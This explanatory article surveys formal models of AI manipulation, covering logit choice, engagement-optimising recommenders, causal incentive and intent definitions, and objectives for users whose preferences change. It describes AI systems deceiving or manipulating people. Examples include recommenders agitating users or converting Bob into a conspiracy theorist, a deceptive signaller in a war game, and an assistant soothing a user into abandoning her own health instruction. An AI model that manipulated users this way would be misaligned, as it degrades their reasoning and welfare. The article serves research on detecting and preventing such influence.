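# Formal Models of AI Manipulation as Exploitation of Human Bounded Rationality

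## What a formal model of manipulation has to specify

Formal models of AI manipulation are mathematical descriptions of how a software system can influence a person by exploiting the ways that person's choices, beliefs or preferences depart from an ideal of good reasoning. Computer scientists and economists have built them mainly for recommenders, which choose the posts, videos or products a user sees next, and for chatbots that run on language models. A recommender that earns money for each minute of viewing may do well by showing people what they enjoy, but also by showing them what they find hard to stop watching. The models are meant to define that difference precisely enough to measure it or to train a system against it.

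The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the line between manipulation and legitimate influence as contentious. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines manipulation as influence that deliberately circumvents or degrades a person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting mental shortcuts and biases or by misrepresenting information.

The underlying philosophical idea is that manipulation bypasses or misuses a person's reason, whereas honest persuasion appeals to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) calls the idea that manipulation is hostile to reason plausible, even compelling, but says it is hard to turn into a definition.

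### Bounded rationality and the logit choice rule

A mathematical treatment has to represent "reason", usually as the perfectly rational agent of economic theory. This agent knows all its options, foresees their consequences and can compute which has the highest utility, a number for how good the agent itself considers an outcome. In the 1950s Herbert Simon proposed replacing it with an agent that has only the information and computing power of real organisms, and he called the result bounded rationality. The term now covers choice or belief formation limited by attention, memory, computation, noise or systematic bias, but perfect rationality still has a role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* separates descriptive theories, which predict what people decide, from normative ones, which supply the standard for judging the decision. A theory of manipulation needs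 both, because it has to predict what a person will do under some influence and provide grounds for calling it a mistake.

For the prediction, most of this literature relies on the logit choice rule, which machine-learning researchers call Boltzmann rationality. A person picks each option with a probability proportional to exp(βu), where u is the option's utility and β, the rationality parameter, sets how reliably the person picks the better option. With two options, a and b, the rule becomes:

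P(a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(u(a) − u(b))))

At β = 0 the person picks each option with probability 0.5. As β goes to infinity, the chance of picking the better option approaches 1, however slight its advantage. If a is better than b by one unit, the chance of picking a is 0.73 at β = 1, 0.88 at β = 2 and 0.99 at β = 5.

The exponential is convenient, but it also has a theoretical justification. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) derives it from satisficing, Simon's word for settling on an option that is good enough. Suppose an observer knows only that a person's choices come, on average, within some margin of the best reward available. The logit rule is the probability distribution that adds no further assumption, and a wider margin means a lower β. The paper also shows that the rule can cover a wide range of behaviour. For example, someone who switches off a robot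 has in effect chosen "off" over "carry on", and a machine can use the rule to infer something about what that person wants.

Logit errors are only noise, which is a problem for modeling manipulation because people's actual errors often have a direction. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists framing effects, loss aversion, anchoring on an irrelevant number and misjudging small probabilities, none of which a single noise parameter can produce. The logit rule also implies that the odds between two options stay the same whatever other options are available, so it can't represent a decoy, a third option that hardly anyone picks but that makes one of the others look better. A common fix keeps the noise but has the person choose by *apparent* utility, which a frame or a display can push away from the true value.

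β is also hard to measure, because only its product with the utility difference enters the formula. A careful person with a weak preference can therefore behave the same way as a careless person with a strong one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that estimating β requires a calibration case in which the utilities are already known. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model on people's choices between its answers, normally treats β as one fixed noise level. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes varying β so that comparisons probably distorted by bias count for less.

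### Repeated decisions and engagement as a reward

The logit rule describes a single choice, but a recommender interacts with the same person repeatedly. The standard model of repeated decisions is the Markov decision process, which has a state (everything about the present situation that affects what happens next), a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from each state to the next under each action, and a reward (a number the system receives at every step). Reinforcement learning searches for a policy, a rule for picking actions, that maximizes the expected total reward up to some horizon, the number of steps that count. A discount factor often shrinks later rewards. With a factor of 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of an immediate one.

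Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *RecoMind*, specified this for a commercial feed. The state is a numerical summary of the user's interests, the latest items shown and the user's reactions to them. An action is choosing one item from about 100 million. The reward is a weighted sum of the predicted probabilities of reactions such as saving an item, and the process ends when the user leaves. The team, who work at Pinterest, trained a policy on simulated users and then tested it on real users of a video platform. Compared with a recommender that looks only one step ahead, the policy increased the number of videos watched for more than ten seconds by 15.81%.

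The industry calls rewards based on clicks, saves, viewing time or return visits "engagement", and companies are optimizing it over longer periods. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), also from Pinterest, define the ideal objective as a discounted sum in which the system scores 1 whenever the user comes back and stays active within a set window. Because return visits are rare, late and hard to attribute to any one recommendation, the team trained Pinterest's ranking models on earlier signals that predict them, such as saves and downloads later in the same session. They also subtracted reward for items that a user opens and abandons almost at once. The method now runs in Pinterest's home feed, search and notifications.

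None of this is evidence of manipulation, since people also return to things they are glad of. *RecoMind* has "user satisfaction" in its subtitle, and Wang and colleagues write of "long-term user value", but both teams measure behaviour and assume that it reflects benefit. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare this assumption to that of a well-meaning party host who refills an empty bowl of potato chips when the guest who emptied it was hoping someone would take it away. They argue that even a platform that aims only to make its users happy can make them worse off if it infers what they want from what they consume.

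### The four parts, and a worked example

Suppose that manipulation means, roughly, steering people through their errors and to their cost. A model of it then has to contain four parts:

- a human model, which describes how a person forms beliefs, chooses and changes, and so predicts the response to whatever the system does;
- a welfare standard, the measure of the person's own interests;
- a baseline, because a cost is always a cost compared with something;
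- an account of what the system optimises, without which a deliberate trap and an unlucky design look the same.

A small example shows how much each matters. A user has reached the end of a video late at night. Stopping is worth 1, continuing is worth 0, and the rationality parameter is 2. By the logit rule, the chance of stopping is 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 0.88. Now the app adds a display, perhaps a countdown over a tempting preview, that makes continuing look worth 1.5. The chance of stopping drops to 1/(1 + e), or 0.27. Since stopping is truly worth 1 and continuing 0, the expected true payoff equals the chance of stopping, so it also falls from 0.88 to 0.27, a loss of 0.61.

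The figures 0.88 and 0.27 depend only on the human model, which consists of the value of β, the two utilities, and the assumption that an apparent bonus influences the user exactly as a real one would. Attributing the difference of 0.61 to the display also requires a baseline, which here is the same app without the display. Whether that difference counts as a loss depends on the welfare standard, which treats the bonus of 1.5 as an illusion. None of these figures depends on what the app optimises.

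Changing one part of the model at a time shows how fragile the answer is, starting with the welfare standard. If the 1.5 is real enjoyment that the user had failed to expect, the expected payoff rises from 0.88 to about 1.37, and the display benefits the user. The user's behaviour is identical in both cases, so no amount of data on when users stop or continue could tell the two cases apart. Tan and colleagues, citing Armstrong and Mindermann, describe an extreme case in which behaviour alone, even with a preference for simple explanations, cannot rule out the hypothesis that people are trying to get what they least want.

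The loss is smaller with a different baseline. If the user would otherwise have opened a rival app whose display adds an apparent bonus of 1, the chance of stopping there would have been 0.5, and the loss from the first app's display is only 0.23.

Making the user more rational can increase the loss. At β = 5 it grows to more than 0.9, because the user acts more reliably on a false appearance. A weak display has the opposite effect. If the apparent bonus is only 0.5, stopping still looks better, so a user with infinite β always stops and loses nothing, while a user with β = 2 stops with probability 0.73 and loses 0.15. Noise and systematic error are therefore separate weaknesses, and a model that combines them into one parameter will wrongly predict who is at risk.

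Suppose the app's objective gives it a reward of 1 whenever the user continues. The countdown display raises its expected reward from 0.12 to 0.73, so any competent optimiser will find it. An app rewarded by the user's true payoff would leave the display out. A designer who added it because it looked smart would cause the same loss of 0.61, but nothing would then push the next version of the app towards a stronger display.

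Published models specify the same four parts in more detail. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulates users who choose by a logit rule and whose preferences drift with what they see. The recommender maximises engagement, and the baseline is a recommender that shows items at random, which stands in for having no recommender. To measure welfare, the paper scores the items a user picked under the real recommender by the preferences the user had when choosing, those the user started with, and those the user would have developed under the random recommender. Kleinberg and colleagues instead split the user into an impulsive self and a forward-looking one, and count only the forward-looking self's preferences as the person's own. Every model makes some choice about which preferences count, and its assessment of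 a system depends on that choice. Behavioural economists have theories about when such a choice is justified.

### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

A modeller has to specify the four parts. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives a different list, of the properties people have in mind when they call an influence manipulative. It reviews earlier definitions and sorts them along four axes.

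A system has an *incentive* to influence someone if doing so would raise its reward in training. Researchers often look for incentives with causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of what an agent can affect and what it is rewarded for. But for a real training process, it is often unclear which variables and arrows belong in the graph.

*Intent* is narrower than incentive, because a system may never learn to act on an incentive. Carroll and colleagues (2023) use the word for behaviour that can be understood as the product of planning towards an objective, without making any claim about machine minds. Intent is hard to measure because there is no agreed test for such planning, and the system's model of the world is usually implicit in its internal workings.

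*Covertness* is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Asking people whether they are aware is unreliable, because the question itself can prompt them to say yes and even the system's designers may not understand what it is doing.

Defining *harm* requires a judgement about which changes in a person are bad, and a comparison with how that person would have changed anyway. Comparing with the person's starting point instead would count a reader who learns something from the news as harmed.

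Incentives correspond to what the system optimises, and harm corresponds to the welfare standard together with the baseline. Covertness has no obvious place among the four parts. The late-night viewer may know what the countdown is for and keep watching anyway, and the figures would still be 0.88 and 0.27. Carroll and colleagues (2023) think covertness is probably a prerequisite for manipulation, because influence that a person knows about is persuasion if they accept it and coercion if they don't. On that view, the example is not yet a case of manipulation, because it doesn't specify what the viewer knows.

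Some researchers avoid the argument over harm by counting all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues (2023) object that this definition would make a tutoring program manipulative if it ordered mathematics exercises to change what students believe, even though the program would be useless if it didn't change their beliefs.

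## Causal definitions of an incentive to influence a person

An incentive is easier to define than harm because designers largely decide what a system is rewarded for and what it can affect. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives the most common definition, which is based on causal influence diagrams.

### Reading the diagram

A causal influence diagram has three types of node. A decision node stands for the agent's choice, such as which post to show. A utility node stands for a quantity the agent tries to maximise, such as clicks. Every other variable, such as the user's opinion, is a structure node. An arrow from one node to another means that the first can directly affect the second, and a missing arrow means that it can't. An arrow into a decision node means that the agent observes that variable before it chooses. The arrows never form a loop.

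The diagram alone contains no numbers, so the modeller gives every node except the decision a function that computes its value from the nodes with arrows into it and a random factor for whatever the diagram omits. The decision node has no function until the agent adopts a policy.

*Agent Incentives* models its simplest recommender with three nodes, which are the choice of posts, the user's opinion and clicks. The posts affect the opinion, and both affect clicks. Suppose the recommender can show a political post, which agitates the user, or a neutral one, which leaves the user calm. Using invented numbers, let expected clicks be 3, plus 1 if the post is neutral, plus 3 if the user is agitated. The neutral post gets 4 clicks and the political post gets 6. A recommender that maximises clicks will show the political post, even though this user clicks more on neutral posts in either mood.

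### The incentive and its graphical test

To find out how much of that reward comes through the user's opinion, Everitt and colleagues change the opinion while leaving the post alone. Let the agent follow an optimal policy π\*, and let X be the variable of interest. Now suppose X took the value it would have had under some decision d, while the agent's actual decision still had all its other effects. There is an *instrumental control incentive* on X if, for every optimal policy, this changes the expected utility:

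E[U with X as it would be under d] ≠ E[U]

Both expectations are conditional on what the agent observes when it decides. In the example, suppose the user still sees the political post but has the opinion that the neutral post would have produced. Clicks fall from 6 to 3, so the agent has an incentive to influence the user's opinion. The political post gets two more clicks than the neutral post overall, because its effect on opinion adds three and its weaker direct appeal subtracts one.

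The functions relating the variables are often unknown, so the paper also proves a criterion that uses only the graph. A diagram *admits* an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision to a utility node through X. "Admits" means that at least one set of functions compatible with the diagram would produce the incentive, so finding a path shows only that the incentive is possible, but if there is no path, the incentive is ruled out. For example, the opinions a user held before seeing any posts may strongly affect clicks, but the recommender can have no incentive to control them because no directed path leads to them from the decision.

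The test also suggests a repair. Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the recommender for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user, instead of for actual clicks. If that model describes the calm user, it predicts 4 clicks for the neutral post and 3 for the political one, so the recommender picks the neutral post. The repair fails if the model has learned from users already agitated by earlier posts. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) generalises the idea to any "delicate" part of the world, such as political beliefs, that designers don't want a system to use as a means to an end.

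### From incentive to intent

The definition describes optimal policies, which a real system may not learn if it has too little data, too little training or too small a model, or if training settles on a mediocre solution (Carroll et al., 2023). Evans and Kasirzadeh use the term "user tampering" for cases where a recommender changes its users as a means to later engagement.

A system may reliably change people without acting in order to change them. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) separate these cases by considering what an agent would do if a result were guaranteed. They say an agent intended an *action* if it performed the action, had an alternative, and expected the action to do at least as well as any other. Intending to affect a *variable* requires a further condition. Some alternative action must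 become at least as good as the chosen one when the variable is certain to take the value it has under the chosen action, whatever the agent does. When an agent has several reasons, the definition fixes several variables together, but it requires the smallest set that meets this condition, so that side effects are not counted as intended.

Two variations on the recommender show how this differs from an incentive. In the first, agitation has no effect on clicks, and the political post is more popular. In the second, the political post is popular enough to get more clicks even though agitation reduces them. In every row of the table, the recommender shows the political post and the user ends up agitated.

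| Effect of agitation on clicks | Political post | Neutral post | Political post, user kept calm | Neutral post, user agitated anyway | Incentive on opinion | Intent to affect opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 3 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 7 | yes | yes |
| None | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 | no | no |
| Costs 2 | 6 | 4 | 8 | 2 | yes | no |

The incentive depends on whether the first and third columns of clicks differ. Intent depends on whether the fourth is at least as high as the first, since the recommender would then switch to the neutral post. The last row is a problem for reading an instrumental control incentive as a motive. The recommender would get more utility if the user stayed calm, but it still has an incentive under the definition, which requires only that the influence change utility in either direction.

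Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also say that an agent intends a particular outcome if it intends to affect the variable that outcome is a value of, considers the outcome possible, and expects no other possible value to be better. A surgeon who removes part of a cancerous lung intends to affect whether the patient lives, but doesn't intend the death that may follow.

Their definition also needs a baseline, which is a reference set of alternative actions. In one of their examples, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both results if the alternative is not working, but only intends to impress her if the alternative is a job with the same pay that would have pleased his parents instead. What a recommender intends will likewise depend on whether the modeller compares it with no recommender or with a rival one.

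Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, found a fault in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intending an outcome. Suppose a recommender's users sometimes fall asleep with the app running, which produces the highest watch time. The definition implies that the recommender intends people to watch only when they fall asleep, even though it can't make them fall asleep. Ward and colleagues instead test each outcome in the circumstances where it occurs, and prove that an agent can then intend only what it believes it can affect. They also prove that intent under their definition has the same graphical test as an instrumental control incentive, which is a directed path from decision to utility through the variable.

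Criminal law leads to a broader concept. For Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, an agent directly intends a result if it meets four conditions:

- it could have acted otherwise;
- it can observe or infer the result;
- it foresees that its action can cause the result;
- it aims at the result, or else had an alternative that it foresaw as less likely to cause it.

The second half of the last condition is controversial. It implies that the recommender intends to agitate the user in all three rows of the table, provided it foresees the agitation, because the neutral post was available. Ashton defends the clause as a description of what courts do. Courts can't observe a defendant's aim directly, so they infer it from the choice, as with someone who knowingly fires a loaded gun at another person's head. Ashton also counts the necessary steps towards an intended result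 as intended, and recognises "oblique" intent for side effects that are almost certain. A person who bombs a plane for the insurance money obliquely intends the passengers' deaths, even if the bomb is unreliable, because the deaths are almost certain if the plan succeeds.

All these definitions refer to what the agent believes or foresees, which is hard to determine for a neural network. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses causal influence diagrams to formalise the related problem of getting a system to reveal what it knows. Ward and colleagues try to avoid the problem by testing only behaviour. They guarantee an outcome and see whether the system acts differently. When they asked GPT-4 whether someone having a heart attack should chew aspirin, it told the user to call for emergency help. When they added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin,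 which suggests that the first answer was intended to get the user to seek help.

Ward and colleagues got a strange result from the same test when they asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making an explosive. GPT-4 translated them, but refused when the prompt added that the user already knew how to make it. Taken literally, this means that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may not have recognised the instructions until the added sentence named the explosive, or the sentence may have shifted it from being helpful to being harmless. The test assumes that an intervention changes one fact and leaves the system's beliefs and goals alone, but changing a prompt can easily break that assumption.

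### Definitions of manipulation and deception

An incentive or an intention to influence someone is not yet manipulation. Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, add conditions on what happens in the person. They describe a language agent's communication as manipulative if:

1. the human registers something from the agent;
2. the human responds in a way that benefits the agent;
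3. the response results from at least one of the following: the agent has bypassed the human's rational deliberation, the human has adopted a faulty mental state, or the human is under pressure because the agent will impose a cost for not complying.

Benefit here means a higher reward or a lower training loss. The benefit condition separates manipulation from error and identifies behaviour that designers can discourage by changing what the agent gains from. Kenton and colleagues leave out intent because it is hard to attribute to AI systems. They also leave out harm to the human because they want to know about this kind of influence even when it does some good.

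The definition is, as they admit, very broad. It covers graphic warnings about smoking, and perhaps a joke that depends on a brief false belief. The third condition causes most of the difficulty. The late-night countdown clearly satisfies that condition only if the bonus it adds is an illusion. "Faulty" therefore needs a standard of correct belief or preference, which the definition doesn't provide.

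Their definition of deception, which they adapt from research on animal signals, has a clearer standard, the truth. An agent deceives a human when the human registers a signal, or the absence of one, and responds in a way that benefits the agent and would be appropriate if the signal meant that X was true, but X is false.

*Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), by Ward, Toni, Belardinelli and Everitt, puts intent back in. It uses structural causal games, which extend the diagrams to several agents, each with its own decisions and utilities. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate the definition. An agent S deceives an agent T about a proposition if:

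1. S intentionally causes T's decision;
2. T believes the proposition, and it is false;
3. S does not believe it.

This framework also defines belief in terms of behaviour. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed the proposition to be true, and would have acted differently if it had observed the proposition to be false.

Sahbane and colleagues illustrate the definition with a war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the signaller knows which. It either defends or retreats. Its opponent sees this choice and wants to attack only a weak signaller. The signaller gets 2 for escaping attack and 1 for doing what suits its type (defending if strong, retreating if weak). In equilibrium, the signaller always defends, and the opponent attacks only if it sees a retreat. A weak signaller gets 2 by defending, but if it honestly retreated,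 it would be attacked and get 1.

The opponent acts as though a weak signaller were strong, so it has a false belief. If the signaller were sure of not being attacked, it would retreat and get 3, so it intends the opponent's decision. The signaller also doesn't believe that it is strong, so all three conditions hold.

The opponent still reasons correctly. Nine out of ten signallers who defend are strong, so holding back is the best reply to what the opponent can see. Deception in this sense works even on a perfectly rational target, with no bias or noise to exploit.

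### How well the causal approach detects manipulation

Carroll and colleagues (2023) argue that an incentive is neither sufficient nor necessary for manipulation. A system may have an incentive and never act on it, and a system with random, untrained parameters could, with tiny probability, behave in a highly manipulative way without one. A more practical worry is that a language model trained only to predict text can learn manipulative tactics by imitating what people wrote, even if influencing a reader never raised its reward. Carroll and colleagues take this as a reason to examine the whole training setup, whereas Kenton and colleagues looked mainly at the objective.

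A more basic limitation is that the graphical test does not depend on how the influence works. If the user in the first example is "informed" instead of "agitated", because the political post truthfully reports an upcoming vote on the user's street, then the user has good reason to click on related posts, but the arrows, the numbers and the incentive are the same. A tutoring program that earns its reward through a student's understanding also has such a path, as does an honest campaigner. Sahbane and colleagues acknowledge that cutting the path between an agent's action and a person's decision stops the agent from deceiving that person, but also from teaching, persuading or coordinating with them.

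Splitting "opinion" into what the user knows and how agitated the user is would separate the two stories, but the verdict would then depend on how the modeller divides the user's mental state into variables. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner found the same difficulty in a version of the trolley problem where someone diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop of track so that it hits one person and stops before reaching five others. The agent intends only the collision if the model has separate variables for the collision and the death, but intends the death if a single variable covers both. Carroll and colleagues (2023) doubt that beliefs and preferences have clean boundaries, and point out that an AI system may represent people in terms that don't match any human division.

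Defenders of the approach accept much of this. Everitt and colleagues say that the graphs can't compare the strength of incentives and don't handle causal relationships that change over time well. They argue that the arrows often follow directly from how designers built the system, so engineers can check for an incentive before anyone has data on users. Farquhar and colleagues concede that a system with no incentive to change people may still change them systematically as a side effect, so they recommend removing incentives only where unplanned effects are unlikely to be bad. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly robust to such effects. Despite their objections, Carroll and colleagues (2023) expect training incentives to cause a significant share of the manipulative behaviour that systems learn in practice.

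A causal model can represent irrationality in the function that determines how the person responds. Ward and colleagues describe a recommender whose user likes either comedy or drama and watches anything that matches this taste or is addictive. The recommender gets a reward of 1 whenever the user watches. It can get the full reward by matching the user's taste or by always showing addictive content, and under either policy it intends the user to watch. To illustrate how interventions work, they then replace the user with one who isn't tempted by addictive content. The matching policy still gets 1, but the addictive policy now gets 0. This comparison identifies the policy that depends on the user's weakness, but only because the modeller has already decided what a user without that weakness would watch.

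## Models in which the person's preferences change

In a causal influence diagram, a user's opinion is one more variable that affects clicks. If that variable represents the user's preferences, influencing it also changes how the user would judge the result. A welfare standard based on the user's preferences can then give different results depending on whether it uses the preferences from before or after the influence.

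*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. If the assistant is trained to maximise her future satisfaction, soothing her worries about health may work better than encouraging healthy habits. Alice would then be satisfied with an outcome that would have horrified her earlier self.

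### The dynamic-reward model

To represent such cases, the paper adds a cognitive state θ to a Markov decision process, producing a dynamic-reward model (DR-MDP). The cognitive state covers anything that affects the person's evaluations, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function R_θ, which scores the AI's behavior as a person in that state would. An action a can change both the state s and the cognitive state θ, with probabilities T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a).

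People in one cognitive state can evaluate what happens to them in another. For example, a sober person can have a firm view about what a bartender should serve them once they are drunk. Each step therefore has one score for each cognitive state. A policy is optimal with respect to a cognitive state θ if it maximises the expected total of that state's score, R_θ, over all H steps, whatever cognitive states the person passes through. The model is *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is optimal with respect to every cognitive state the person could reach.

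In one of the paper's examples, a recommender can either show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state.

| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Score under Bob's natural preferences | 10 | −100 |
| Score under his influenced preferences | −100 | 100 |

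Natural Bob never wants to see this material, even at times when he would be a conspiracy theorist, while Influenced Bob always wants to see it, even at times when he would have stopped being one. The two disagree about the best policy, so the example is normatively ambiguous.

Suppose the recommender maximises *real-time reward*, which scores each step by the preferences Bob has at that step. He starts in his natural state, so the first conspiracy theory scores −100. Every later one scores 100, for a total of 100H − 200 over H steps, whereas doing nothing earns 10H. Doing nothing scores higher over two steps (20 to 0), but influence scores higher over three (100 to 30), and its lead grows with every further step. Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning come closest to this objective, because they count each click as the user makes it.

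According to Carroll and colleagues, inferring from correct scores that real-time reward makes Bob better off assumes that scores from different selves are on one scale, and that a person's good is their sum. They also construct a case where the objective conflicts with a preference that both selves share. The person scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0 in one cognitive state, and inaction at 25 and influence at 20 in the other, so both selves prefer inaction at every step. Real-time reward nevertheless favours influence at every step except the last, because influence keeps the person in the state with the higher scores.

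### Optimising the preferences a person starts with

One remedy is to score everything by the person's initial preferences, but the result depends on what those preferences are. If Bob starts in his natural state, the recommender leaves him alone. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the recommender learns his preferences, the highest-scoring policy keeps him one and pushes him back if he recovers. The paper calls this reward lock-in.

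Optimising a person's initial preferences can also give an assistant a reason to change that person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An assistant that optimises this ambition will motivate him to become a poet and keep encouraging him, although he then hates being one and scores every further step at −10.

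Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model lock-in for people who rely on personal assistants while social conditions change. The user's values are V, the assistant's record of them is M, and E is the set of values that best fits current conditions:

dV/dt = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

dM/dt = λ(V − M)

Here α is how strongly the assistant pulls users towards their recorded values, w is how fast users adapt to their surroundings, and λ is how fast the assistant updates its record. If E drifts at a constant speed, users' values eventually trail it by (α + λ)/(λw) steps. With the paper's default settings (α = 0.1, λ = 0.1, w = 0.05), the lag is 40 steps, compared with 20 if the assistant exerts no pull. Raising λ to 0.5 and keeping the other defaults cuts the lag from 40 steps to 24.

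The paper proves that any fixed positive α reduces the user's welfare under these assumptions. This nearly follows from the definition of α as a pull towards the past. The welfare standard is also debatable, because it counts a user who resists a bad social norm as poorly adapted. Tomašev and colleagues say they are not making an ethical prescription and note that such resistance may be morally necessary.

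Faster updating helps their users because the users' surroundings keep changing their values. Bob's surroundings don't have this effect, and Carroll and colleagues warn that periodically relearning his preferences might only confirm that he wants to stay a conspiracy theorist.

### Eight candidate objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in whose evaluation counts.

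| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | What it permits | What it forbids | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Influence that raises later scores enough to repay its cost | Influence that doesn't pay off within the horizon | Converts Bob, and can override a preference that every self shares |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Any influence the person ends up favouring | Influence the person ends up regretting | Converts Bob even when there is only one step |
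| Initial reward | The person at the start | Changes that serve the starting goals | Changes of mind that get in their way | Locks preferences in, and makes Derek an unhappy poet |
| Natural-shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | Influence that this person would favour | Influence that only an influenced self would favour | Still pushes Derek into poetry, and gives no credit for improvements that need the system |
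| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment | Actions that leave preferences evolving as they would without the system | All other influence on preferences, good or bad | Often leaves only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, one step ahead | Influence that pays immediately | Influence that pays only later | Allows clickbait, and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged reward | One cognitive state that the designer picks | Whatever that self favours | Whatever that self opposes | The designer has to pick correctly, and pursuing that self's goals can still change the person into someone else |
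| ParetoUD | Every self the person could become | Influence that no self scores below inaction | Anything that some self scores below inaction | Often leaves only inaction |

A system following Pareto-unambiguous desirability (ParetoUD) considers only the policies that every self finds at least as good as inaction, and picks one that can't be made better for any self without making it worse for another. In one example, Taylor is stuck choosing between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which is better, but every self agrees that staying stuck is worst, so the system may act, by encouraging either career.

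Such agreement is rare in the paper's other cases. The researchers worked out the optimal policies for five small examples, and only constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD never led to behaviour they labelled undesirable. The constrained objective avoided such behaviour because its optimal policy was inaction in all five examples, and ParetoUD's was inaction in four. The paper concludes that all eight objectives either risk undesirable influence or are impractically cautious. Five toy examples can show that an objective sometimes fails, but not how often it would fail with real users.

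Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that ParetoUD is close to useless as a guide because it would probably recommend inaction in most real settings. Carroll and colleagues accept that it is very conservative, but suggest that designers should reconsider building a system that can do nothing unambiguously good.

Inaction is also hard to define. A recommender has to show something, so in their clickbait example the researchers treat showing ordinary news as inaction, a choice they call somewhat arbitrary.

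### How far ahead the system looks

Carroll and colleagues say that an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy makes the person's cognitive states change differently than they would if the system did nothing. This is broader than an instrumental control incentive because it includes side effects. If a system's only goal were to act randomly, and its random actions happened to change people, it would have an incentive for influence in this sense.

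Researchers had disagreed about whether a shorter horizon removes such incentives. Some recommended systems that look only one step ahead, while others had examples in which a single step was enough for influence to pay. The paper explains the disagreement by separating three effects of a longer horizon:

- It makes more kinds of influence possible, since some take many steps to carry out.
- It gives influence time to repay its initial cost, as happens with Bob at the third step.
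- It can reveal costs that come later. Clickbait scores well today but makes users distrust the recommender, so a system that looks one step ahead will choose it and one that looks further ahead won't. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

A theorem establishes the second effect for deterministic models with a finite number of states and two cognitive states, where the change from one cognitive state to the other is irreversible. If the long-run average real-time reward after the change can exceed the best average without it, every optimal policy causes the change once the horizon is long enough.

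The effects can also combine, so that the same influence is optimal at some horizons and not at others. In one constructed example, inaction gives a reward of 1 per step. Influence gives −10 on each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, eventually becoming negative. A system with a horizon of one step can't change the person. With a horizon of two to five steps it can, but inaction gives a higher total reward. Influence gives the higher total from 6 to 15 steps, and inaction does again from 16 onwards. Someone who shortened the horizon from 20 steps to 10 for safety would therefore create an incentive to influence the person, which is what they were trying to remove.

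Designers may also misjudge how far ahead their system optimises. Suppose a recommender always picks the video with the highest predicted watch time for the rest of the session, and its owners keep retraining the predictions on the resulting behaviour. The recommender plans only one choice at a time, but each round of retraining improves its policy as a standard reinforcement learning method would. If the predictions are accurate and the environment is stable, it converges on the policy that a long-horizon planner would choose.

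### Two stories with the same mathematics

Carroll and colleagues argue that looking for a ninth objective that handles every case may be hopeless, because the model can leave out what matters. For example, Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which energises her, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. When tired, she scores doing nothing at 10 and a nudge at −100. When energised, she scores doing nothing at −100 and a nudge at 100, and wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired and won't want it.

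Diana's case has the same numbers as Bob's, and the actions have the same effects on the cognitive state. Yet many people would say that the recommender should leave Bob alone and the trainer should nudge Diana. If both judgements are right, a system whose objective depends only on the model's mathematics will get one of them wrong, because it will treat Bob and Diana alike.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes that people whose values change should decide by a weighted combination of their past, present and future values. Weighting the selves this way doesn't avoid the problem. If Bob's two selves count equally, conspiracy theories average 0 per step and inaction averages −45, so the recommender should convert him. Natural Bob needs about 65% of the weight to prevent this, but if tired Diana gets the same weight, the trainer never nudges her.

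A technical fix is to include θ in the ordinary state and write one reward function that depends on it. Carroll and colleagues prove that any objective that scores whole histories can be converted into an ordinary Markov decision process with the same optimal policies. But someone has to choose the objective before the conversion, so the fix doesn't settle whose evaluation should count.

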